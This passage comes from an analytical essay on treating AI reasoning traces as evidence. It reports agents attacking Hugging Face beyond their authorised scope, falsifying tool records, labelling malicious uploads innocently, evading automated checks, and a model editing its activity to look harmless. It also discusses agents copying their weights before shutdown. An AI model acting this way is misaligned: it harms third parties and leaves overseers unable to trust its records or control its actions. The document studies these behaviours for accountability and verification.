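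One episode comes close to the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues proposed. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. It sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. Most of the other agents never got far enough to show what they would have done with anything they found. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something external shut them down.

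### What the agents knew

ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and the traces show that at least some understood this put Hugging Face off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is about as incriminating as a trace can be, because the agent recognised the limit, gave its reasons for exceeding it, and went on with the attack. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s grades of culpability, it would be good evidence of knowledge.

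Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. At least one declined. It inferred that another agent was uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided to stay away from malicious activity. Its refusal makes it harder to argue that agents in this situation couldn't have recognised the attack as wrong, although it is a single case and the investigators published only a paraphrase. Another agent had a key it could have used to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It left them alone on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

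The excerpts about concealment are harder to interpret. One agent considered keeping a method off the board "to avoid swarm and service patch". It may have wanted to stop Hugging Face's staff from learning about the flaw and fixing it, or mainly to keep other agents from crowding in. Another looked for a less suspicious way to load some code. An AI analyst thought the agent was trying to get past an automated filter, though it also sounds like hiding from people.

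The investigators found that agents often reasoned about evading automated security checks and very rarely about evading humans. Yet some agents submitted malicious files to Hugging Face with innocent descriptions, such as "isolated diagnostics". These false descriptions are better evidence of deception than the reasoning is, since they have few other uses.

### Matching reasoning to messages

Investigators could use the message board to check traces against each other. In one case, an agent had somebody's email credentials and considered writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access. It reasoned that this might count as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), so it posted a request on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent's trace shows it receiving the request, reasoning that the email would be unwanted contact, and sending a veto. The first agent then noted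 the veto in its reasoning and apparently dropped the plan.

Two private traces and the messages between them tell the same story. It would be difficult to dismiss the first agent's doubts as text with no effect, because they led it to send a question and the answer changed its plan. (The agent that sent the veto had also found the Hugging Face credentials and developed the first break-in, so its scruples were rather selective.)

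Traces also help explain actions that did not improve an agent's own score. Several agents set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after they had submitted their work and were no longer running to read it. One wrote that this was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." An observer could have guessed from the script alone that the agent was helping others, and the trace confirms it.

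To estimate how much of the activity their transcripts covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's traffic, though the transcripts record only slightly over 90% of it.

They could still misread the traces. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a large project until their third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. Agents also called themselves "poisoned" if they had seen their flag by an illegitimate route, a term that a newcomer could easily misunderstand.

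### Missing records and a sympathetic reader

Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% also contain tool records that agents had partly falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. These problems mainly weaken the transcripts as evidence of what the agents did, because a search for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer found none.

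That absence is odd because the agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried hard to alter the record of their actions, yet they wrote out these plans in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may not have learned to worry about their traces being graded because OpenAI tries not to train on traces. If so, the traces were informative in this case partly because of that policy.

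The public has seen much less of the reasoning than the investigators did. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 raw snippets, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed them to publish only 30. They paraphrased others and marked the parts they weren't sure they understood. An adjudicator who relied on the published report would therefore often be reading a paraphrase instead of the raw trace.

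The investigators also read only a small part of the material themselves. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Sol, one of the two models in the attack, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analyzing. When one analyst described the malicious submission labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the act was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

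The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Sol's known bias favours the attackers, so findings against the attackers, such as that they knew the attack was out of scope, are somewhat more credible. For the same reason, the finding that they rarely tried to deceive people is less credible.

### Who set the terms?

METR had proposed more thorough investigations in July, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. Companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would try to establish the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training had produced them. To do this, they would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and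 search the training data.

At OpenAI, the investigators got transcripts and interviews but could not run the main model or investigate how its training had led to the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody could therefore remove a sentence from a trace and see what the agent did next. Nor could anyone test the reported motive directly by telling the agents that no scorer would read their transcripts and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face.

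OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed to only seven questions, including one it requested itself, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The company could remove any non-public information from the report. Critics argue that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent, particularly when the investigators need the company's goodwill to be invited back.

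Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the credits, and according to the report, OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions.

The investigators also praise OpenAI for supplying more data when they asked. Their first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and they discovered the falsified tool records only after getting a much larger set on their third visit. This is a good defence of their honesty, but the arrangement is less reassuring, because OpenAI could have declined to invite them back and the public report would then have lacked that discovery.

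### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, during a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

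AISI is fairly confident that the agents were trying to complete the exercise. It is less sure when they understood that they were acting in the real world, and its analysis of that question gave a "mixed picture". However, in its later test with an edited summary, telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did not reduce the attacks.

It would also be harder to show that these agents knowingly broke a rule. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and had not told them to avoid social engineering, whereas ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to one flaw. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly.

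### California's lawsuit

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

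Press accounts of the complaint mention no quotations from reasoning traces. The state may not need any, because both claims concern the company's conduct and don't obviously depend on what its agents wanted. Traces could still help show what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's technical report records that in May agents were communicating in unexpected ways. Wijk and colleagues obtained a transcript from 26 June in which an agent gained administrator access to the shared software store and noticed that others had made a bulletin board there. OpenAI investigated an outage of the store in early July and approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July. If the state could show that someone at the company had read the transcript by then, the transcript would be evidence that OpenAI had been warned, whether or not the reasoning in it was faithful.

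The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (quoted in Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The July traces would support this well if "monitors" means automated checks, but only weakly if it means people. California may have trouble getting the traces, however. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

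### Which findings would survive a hostile hearing?

OpenAI could hardly dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, which recovered a record of the attack from its own systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledged that the models' actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks.

The finding that agents knew they were out of scope should hold for the agents quoted, because their instructions, reasoning and actions all agree. Extending it to all 700 agents would be risky, because the investigators tested this point on only 10 to 30 transcripts. They found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the task. But even if those transcripts were a fair sample and the classifier missed nothing, up to about 10% of agents could have thought so if the sample was 30, and up to about 26% if it was 10. This uncertainty would matter little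 if a single knowing agent were enough to breach the rule.

A cross-examiner could cast much more doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people. It depends on a sympathetic analyst finding little deception in incomplete records, and the false labels on malicious code are evidence against it. The investigators also found that only three to six agents considered alerting humans, and that none did so. That finding is stronger, because an analyst biased towards the agents would have had no reason to overlook an attempt to do the right thing.

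The claim that the agents as a group mainly wanted to understand the scorer would probably meet a balance-of-probabilities standard, but the split of 60 to 30 would not. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and took all 100 agents from a single hour. If 16 of the 60 agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the other group would be larger.

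A red line against breaking into other people's systems would apply whichever motive the agents had, so an adjudicator might never have to decide between the two. The motive would matter more to OpenAI's engineers. If they had believed that the agents were only stealing answers, they might have focused on guarding the answers, even though the agents already knew how to calculate them.

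## How could an outside party trust a trace?

The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack got their transcripts from OpenAI, whose agents they were investigating. A rival government would want proof that such transcripts were complete and unaltered. Lawyers call the documented history of a piece of evidence, from its creation to the hearing, its chain of custody. A reasoning trace can become unreliable at several points in that chain, with different effects on the case for intent.

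### From the run to the hearing

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical dispute was working for one of its developer's customers. The developer may never have stored the trace, or may have deleted it after a month to save space. In either case, the missing trace isn't evidence about the agent's aim. If the developer deleted it after hearing of the accusation, the deletion is some evidence against the developer, but it doesn't show what the agent wrote. Partial loss is harder to notice. Software that drops the oldest text from a long run may drop the passage where the agent rejected a plan, and the rest can still look complete.

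The customer's copy is probably a summary, because developers usually hold back the raw text. Error rates measured on raw traces don't apply to summaries. In the earlier invented example, an incriminating sentence appeared in 40% of guilty runs and 2% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. Suppose a summariser keeps that sentence half the time, and makes a rejected idea sound like a plan in another 2% of innocent runs. The summary is then incriminating in 20% of guilty runs and 3% of innocent ones, and the ratio falls to about 7.

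Editing is worse because people do it with the case in mind, and test runs can't measure how often it happens. Even a small chance of forgery limits how strong the evidence from a sentence can be. If 40% of guilty agents and 0.1% of innocent ones write a particular sentence, its likelihood ratio is 400. Adding a 5% chance that somebody would plant the sentence in a trace that lacked it lowers the ratio to about 8. The accuser would then gain more from proving the file authentic than from collecting better statistics about the model.

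A hearing between two governments will often need a translation of the trace. Translators tend to tidy up fragments, so a note like "copy weights out? before shutdown" could become a firm statement of intent. A paraphrase in the same language can have the same effect. The adjudicator should keep the original alongside any translation or paraphrase, and at least one translator should work without knowing the accusation.

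The trace may also come from the wrong model. A developer that has lost the original trace might run its current model on the same prompt and submit the result, which is evidence only of what the current model writes. Even a genuine log may record only a product name, which doesn't identify the snapshot that produced the trace if the developer has since replaced it.

### Searching a million runs

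A genuine and complete trace can still mislead if somebody picked it out of a large archive. If a harmless system writes an alarming line once in 10,000 runs, a search of a million runs will find about 100 such lines, so finding one is no evidence that the system is dangerous.

Suppose one run in that million was a real escape attempt, and that an agent trying to escape writes the line 40% of the time.

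| | Runs in the archive | Expected runs with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Escape attempt | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 100 |

A run that the search turns up has about a 0.4% chance of being the attempt. Suppose instead that investigators had singled out one run before reading any traces, because weights had turned up on a server it had contacted, and that this alone made the odds of an attempt 1 to 10. The line has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.0001 = 4,000 in both cases, but in the second it raises the odds to 400 to 1. An adjudicator therefore needs to know whether the accuser singled out the run on other evidence before reading its trace, or found it by searching traces for such a line.

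The total number of alarming lines can also be informative. A harmless system would produce roughly 80 to 120 in a million runs, so 300 would suggest that something was wrong, though it wouldn't show which runs were at fault. The defence can also select traces, by handing over only ten clean ones from fifty similar runs.

### Sealing the record

Ordinary tools can prevent much of this. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. A developer could send the hash of each trace to an outside body as soon as the run ended, without revealing the text. If the trace later became evidence, the adjudicator would hash the submitted file and compare the result with the original hash. A digital signature identifies who lodged the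 hash, and a time stamp records when. If each entry also includes the hash of the one before, nobody can remove an entry from the middle without detection.

A complete list of hashes also makes it harder for a party to disclose only the traces that help its case. The list fixes the number of runs before anyone knows which will matter, so an adjudicator can pick some at random and demand the files.

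None of this proves that the original file was accurate. A developer could edit a trace and then hash it, or leave a run off the list. If hashes are lodged within seconds of each run, a developer who wanted to cheat would have to falsify traces routinely, before anyone had accused it of anything. A hash lodged a day after the accusation is nearly worthless. Sealing also would not have exposed the tool records that agents falsified in the Hugging Face attack, because those records were already false when the runs ended.

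### Running the model again

Inspectors could test whether a model really wrote a trace by running the preserved model on the same inputs, but they should not expect an exact copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it picked the most likely token at every step. Outputs can differ because computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions affects the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

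Models usually choose tokens partly at random as well, but this is less of a problem than it sounds. The software generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone with the seed can generate them again. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues study, the software adds a random number to the network's score for each possible token and picks the highest total. A checker feeds the finished trace through the model and computes, at each position:

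gap = (score + noise of the token the checker would pick) − (score + noise of the token in the trace)

The noise is first multiplied by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. In an invented example with a temperature of 1, the network scores "backup" at 5.0, "archive" at 4.0 and "weights" at 1.0, and the seed adds noise of 0.2, 1.1 and 0.3. The totals are 5.2, 5.1 and 1.3, so the checker expects "backup". If the trace has "archive", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the trace has "weights", the gap is 3.9, which is too large for rounding to explain.

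With the right seed, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the check could also distinguish a model from a copy of itself stored at lower precision, almost without error, so it should be good at exposing a trace from a different version. Detecting an edited sentence is harder. The experiments covered wrong settings and simulated software faults, and usually averaged the gaps over hundreds or thousands of tokens. A planted sentence might be ten tokens long and would probably leave several large gaps in a row, but somebody should measure how reliably this happens before a court depends on the check.

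*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) makes the more optimistic assumption that output is perfectly repeatable if the seed, software and type of chip are all the same. Validators can then re-run a few segments and catch a tampered one. Karvonen and colleagues agree that special software can make results identical on fixed hardware, but commercial services often mix chips and programs. Spot checks also suit routine auditing better than a dispute. An inspector who checks 10 of 100 segments has only a 10% chance of catching a single altered one, so a disputed trace needs to be checked in full.

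If nobody kept the seed, inspectors can still calculate how probable each token was. That shows whether the model could plausibly have written the text, but not that it did. Fingerprints of the activations have a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could run any text through the model and submit valid fingerprints.

A developer could still get around a seeded check by running the agent with hundreds of seeds and submitting the most innocent-looking trace with its seed. The trace would pass because the model did write it. An outside body could prevent this by supplying the seed before the run. The check also doesn't verify the prompt or the tool results, so developers would need to seal those too.

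### What exists and what is proposed

Re-running the model requires access to its weights, which are probably the developer's most valuable secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show cryptographically that a computation was done correctly without revealing its private contents. But according to figures that Karvonen and colleagues collected, one system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a small Llama model, so a million-token trace would take about 84 years.

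Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose running such checks in a data centre that both sides have inspected, with purpose-built verification hardware in the data centres under scrutiny. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

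*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how a US–Chinese agreement on large training runs might work. Laboratories would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly run technical secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could request managed access, an arms-control arrangement in which inspectors see enough to check a claim while the host shields the rest.

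| Safeguard | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, time-stamped hashes | Nobody has changed the file since that moment | Tools exist, but no AI treaty requires them |
| Re-running with the seed | The model would choose nearly all the same tokens | Research software for open-weight models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The computation was correct | Too slow for long traces |
| Shared data centre and verification hardware | Both sides' rules were followed | Proposal |
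| Managed access | What inspectors find on site | Established in arms control, proposed for AI |

Daley mainly worries that access which reassures one side also exposes the other. He wants monitoring systems to separate the fact that proves compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected party verify what the systems collected. That separation is plausible for a count of chips but would be harder for a trace, because the meaning of an incriminating sentence depends on the surrounding text, which may contain a customer's files or details of a military system. Inspectors who saw only the sentence would have the same problem as an adjudicator given a selective quotation.

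### What current rules require

US federal courts have no special rule for reasoning traces. As with any other exhibit, a party authenticating a trace needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would add a reliability test when a party offers an AI system's conclusions without an expert witness. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) includes a revised draft that would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the draft note, courts would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

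The draft covers evidence that would count as expert opinion if it came from a human witness, so it would probably apply to an AI monitor's verdict that a trace reveals an escape plan. It probably wouldn't apply to a trace offered only to show what the agent wrote. The committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), would require a party to prove that an exhibit was more likely than not authentic once the opponent had produced real evidence that generative AI fabricated it. That test also suits traces poorly, because generative AI writes every genuine trace and a forger could type a false one by hand.

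Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee declined to advance Rule 707 in May, and expert panels in October had trouble distinguishing AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, officials were slowly moving towards shelving the project, Overley reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). Ontario is further along. Its Civil Rules Committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts behind AI-generated evidence, and Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) expected a final text soon.

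Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. It lists events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but doesn't mention reasoning text. Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A developer could arguably comply by recording that an agent ran a backup at 14:02 and discarding everything it wrote beforehand.

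These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment published in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement. VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into products. A general coding agent may fall outside both groups. So for now, a developer could delete the trace in the hypothetical dispute without breaching these rules, and a treaty that relied on traces would have to set its own retention period.

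### When a party withholds the trace

A developer that has kept the trace may still refuse to release it. Competitors could learn from raw reasoning how to train a similar model, and governments will cite security if the agent worked for a ministry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives another reason in a January 2026 brief with the same title as the 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum declines to recommend publishing internal traces because public exposure would pressure developers to sanitise them. This is a fair argument against publication, but a much weaker one against showing a trace to a tribunal in confidence, particularly if the treaty also limits how others may use it.

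Both sides would probably cite the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors died. Britain argued that Albania had at least known about the minefield. The International Court of Justice, or ICJ (1949), could not establish who had laid it. But Albania's exclusive control of its territory made direct proof hard for Britain to obtain, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

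The Court also held that Albania's control did not by itself prove knowledge or shift the burden of proof, and that the inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. It found that the known facts, taken together, met this standard, and it held Albania responsible. Albania watched the channel so closely that it had fired towards passing ships. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Albania had never protested about the mines or opened an investigation.

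A developer or ministry controls a trace at least as completely as Albania controlled its coast, so the case for freer inference applies here too. But in the backup dispute, the logs record only an authorised backup, so an adjudicator would have no series of facts leading to a single conclusion. If the weights had turned up abroad and the state had refused to investigate, the accuser's position would be much more like Britain's. Even then, the adjudicator would have to infer an agent's purpose, which is harder to infer from outside than a government's knowledge, which the Court inferred in Britain's case.

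The judgment also contains a closer parallel that favours the party withholding the evidence. The Court asked Britain for naval orders that might have shown whether its ships were there to spy on Albania's defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal and judged the voyage by what the ships had done.

Völkerrechtsblog reports that the ICJ and the law-of-the-sea tribunal have mostly avoided drawing negative inferences when a state withholds documents. The arbitral tribunals in *Guyana v. Suriname* and the Chagos case found a better solution, in which the tribunal itself or an expert it appointed examined sensitive documents in private.

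Private examination would also make a refusal to share the trace more informative. To use invented figures, if publication were the only option, 95% of guilty developers and 90% of innocent ones might refuse. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so a refusal would be almost no evidence of guilt. If a trusted expert could read the trace in confidence, perhaps 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent would still refuse, and the ratio would be 8. Drafters who want a refusal to count against a party should therefore first give innocent parties a safe way to comply.

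## When should stated intent outweigh benign outputs or activations?

Suppose an expert has read the agent's reasoning trace in confidence and found it genuine and complete. The agent wrote that it wanted to copy its weights out before shutdown, but the server logs show only an authorised backup and the deception probe raised no alarm. The adjudicator must still decide whether this is a breach and, if not, whether anyone may act on the stated intent. No treaty or court has set a rule for weighing AI reasoning traces, so the adjudicator would have to borrow from law written for people and states.

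### Why the law waits for an act

Most legal systems don't punish a thought on its own. The *Model Penal Code* requires every offence to include a voluntary act or a failure to do something the person was able to do. A man who writes in his diary that he will rob a bank hasn't yet committed a crime. If the police later find him outside the bank with a gun, prosecutors can use the diary to show why he was there.

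One reason for this rule is that people contemplate many more crimes than they commit, and may change their minds. This applies quite well to models, since OpenAI's Astra reasoned about contacting other agents roughly twenty times as often as it tried to. Another reason is that a state looking for guilty thoughts would have to pry into everyone's private life, but this matters little for a model whose developer already records what it writes.

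The law does punish people who try and fail. The Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly corroborates the person's purpose. Its examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, and carrying tools that have no lawful use in the circumstances. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", which can be stricter. A man named Geddes was convicted of attempted false imprisonment after a teacher saw him in the boys' lavatories of a school. His rucksack contained a knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1996, holding that he had only got ready, because he had never approached a pupil. A jury applying the Code could probably have convicted him.

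Anyone drafting a red line against attempted self-copying would have to choose between these approaches. An agent that has rented an unapproved server and split its weight files into small pieces has probably taken a substantial step. Under the English test, this might not count as an attempt until the agent starts sending the pieces.

Text that stays in the trace shouldn't count as the step, because the same sentence would then be both the thought and the proof that the agent had acted on it. A transfer script saved to disk could count, because it is an output. So could a message asking another agent to copy the weights, since the Code makes it an offence to ask someone to commit a crime, even if they refuse.

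### How states prove each other's intent

The closest precedents for accusing a government of having an intention come from the ICJ, which has ruled three times on whether a state committed genocide. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group at least in part, so proof of mass killing isn't enough. In Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the ICJ (2007) required "fully conclusive" evidence for such grave charges, even though a state's responsibility for genocide is not criminal, as the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains.

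The Court also held that, unless the claimant could demonstrate a general plan, intent could be inferred only from a pattern of conduct that "could only point to the existence of such intent". Croatia later complained, in its own case against Serbia, that this test was too restrictive. In *Application of Genocide Convention* (2015), the ICJ replied that the test had always implied reasonableness, meaning that genocidal intent must be "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" from the acts.

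An accuser might argue that the inference test doesn't apply because a reasoning trace is a general plan. That argument would be weak if it rested on one sentence from one run. The Court was also referring to a state's plan, and a model's reasoning isn't government policy.

The 2015 case also involved evidence rather like a trace, a transcript of President Franjo Tuđman and military leaders discussing Operation Storm on the island of Brioni, days before the Croatian offensive began in August 1995. Serbia relied on this transcript in a counter-claim. The ICJ found that some of the physical acts that can constitute genocide had taken place, but that neither the transcript nor the pattern of conduct established an intent to destroy the group. A record of planners' own words can therefore fail to prove a specific aim, even when serious harm follows.

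In 2007 the ICJ observed that the parties argued about the significance of such material and whether the other side was quoting it out of context, but rarely disputed its authenticity. The Court weighed reports by their source, the process that produced them and their character, for example whether they contained statements against interest. Courts tend to trust such statements because people seldom invent things that damage themselves. A model that has never learned to adjust what it writes for its readers has no such reason to avoid damaging statements, so its admissions deserve less of this extra trust.

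In the most recent judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ found on 19 November, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, during military operations in 2017. This was the first time the Court had held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). Myanmar said it had been responding to insurgents. The majority answered that a genocidal aim can coexist with a military one, and that a wish to punish the population could not explain the scale and methods of the violence.

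By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't win merely by showing that the backup had a legitimate purpose, because an agent can do its job and also have a forbidden aim. The accuser would still need some fact that the legitimate purpose doesn't explain, such as files split into pieces just small enough to avoid an alarm.

The dissenting judges thought the majority had diluted the standard by relying cumulatively on contextual material, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), agrees that the Court kept its strict tests but assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before, and considers this legitimate on the whole. An AI tribunal could face the same dispute, because a case built from a reasoning trace, a probe and some odd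 network traffic also combines pieces of evidence that each prove little.

Martin (2026), in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*, notes that people debating this standard often conflate three questions: how certain the judges must be, what they may infer from conduct, and whether intent means purpose or knowledge. Drafters of a red line could answer each separately. They also needn't apply the genocide standard to every violation, since the certainty the Court requires depends on how serious the allegation is.

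### Combining the three channels

The following figures are illustrative. "Guilty" means that the agent really was trying to get its weights out.

| Evidence in the backup dispute | Guilty runs | Innocent runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace states the aim | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Outputs look benign | 50% | 99% | 0.51 |
| Probe is silent | 30% | 95% | 0.32 |

If the three channels are independent, the adjudicator can multiply the ratios, which gives about 9.6. The final probability of guilt then depends heavily on the starting probability. A starting probability of 1 in 1,000 rises to about 1%, while 1 in 10 rises to about 52%. If the adjudicator had seen only the outputs and the probe, the 1 in 10 would have fallen to under 2%.

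If the run contained a preparatory step instead of benign outputs, such as splitting the weight files, and that step were 50 times as common in guilty runs as in innocent ones, the combined ratio would be about 947. The probability of guilt would then exceed 99% in the second case and reach 49% in the first. The step changes the result more than any plausible improvement to the probe would.

Treating the channels as independent is risky, however. The 95% figure for the probe comes almost entirely from innocent runs without the sentence, since only 1% contain it. The adjudicator needs to know how the probe behaves when the sentence is present, and the table doesn't show this. Two very different probes could both have produced its figures:

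- The first probe reacts to the words themselves. It stays silent in 25% of the runs that contain the sentence, whether they are guilty or innocent. Its silence in the disputed run is then worthless, and the 52% becomes 77%.
- The second probe can tell a real plan from an idle remark. When the sentence is present, it stays silent in 10% of guilty runs and 95% of innocent ones. Its silence then strongly favours the defence, and the 52% becomes 26%.

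Testers can avoid this problem by counting how many guilty and innocent runs show the whole combination of signs, but they would need about 10,000 innocent runs to collect 100 that contain the sentence.

The 1% may also be wrong. If it came from 2 innocent runs in 200, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which would put the 52% anywhere from about 23% to 90%. An expert who reported only the 52% would hide most of this uncertainty. The calculation is still useful because it shows both sides which numbers they need to argue about.

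### How sure for which decision?

A finding of breach is only one of the decisions that a trace might support. An authority could also open an inquiry, order an inspection, or halt the agent for a while. It needs less certainty for some of these than for others, because the costs of a mistake differ. If p is the probability of guilt, acting is worthwhile on average when

p > C / (C + B)

where C is the cost of acting against an innocent agent and B is the benefit of acting against a guilty one. Here are some invented costs and benefits.

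| Decision | C, in $ million | B, in $ million | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Order an inspection | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Halt the agent for a week | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Find a breach | 950 | 50 | 95% |

On these figures, the case that ended near 1% justifies an inquiry but not an inspection, while the case that ended near 52% justifies every step short of a finding of breach. Courts don't set their standards this way, and the ICJ has never attached a percentage to "fully conclusive". The formula is most useful for the earlier decisions, where an authority must weigh the burden on the developer against the risk to everyone else.

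In the Myanmar judgment, the Court also applied different standards of proof to different claims. According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), it required fully conclusive evidence of genocide itself, but only a high level of certainty, appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation, that Myanmar had failed in its duties to prevent and punish. The duty to investigate requires even less evidence, and arises once a state has reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act.

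Li and colleagues make a similar point about research evidence, with the example of a university auditing a model it uses as a tutor. Their experiments would justify using a monitor to flag answers that a supposed authority had swayed, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. An adjudicator could likewise accept a trace as grounds for an inspection and reject it as proof of a breach without contradiction.

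### A stated aim with an attempted act

If the agent writes that it wants to escape and then starts sending its weights to an unapproved server, the trace and the act together can justify a finding of breach under a rule against attempts. But the act has to be suspicious even without the trace. If the only step is opening a connection to the backup host, which occurs in half of guilty runs and a quarter of innocent ones, the likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 50, and the probability of guilt falls from 99% to 81%. That is easily enough to justify a halt, but not a finding on a grave charge.

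The trace is most useful for explaining an act that could have more than one purpose or that the agent broke off. Under the Code, a person who completely and voluntarily abandons an attempt has a defence, but not if they stopped because they thought they were about to be caught. If an agent stopped a transfer partway, server logs would show only that the transfer ended. The trace might show that the agent decided the transfer was wrong, which would support the defence, or that it had noticed a monitor, which would undermine it.

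Inspectors may also want to set a trap, such as a decoy server. The Code judges an attempt by the facts as the person believed them to be, so an agent that sent its weights to the decoy, thinking it was real, could still have made an attempt.

### A stated aim with benign outputs

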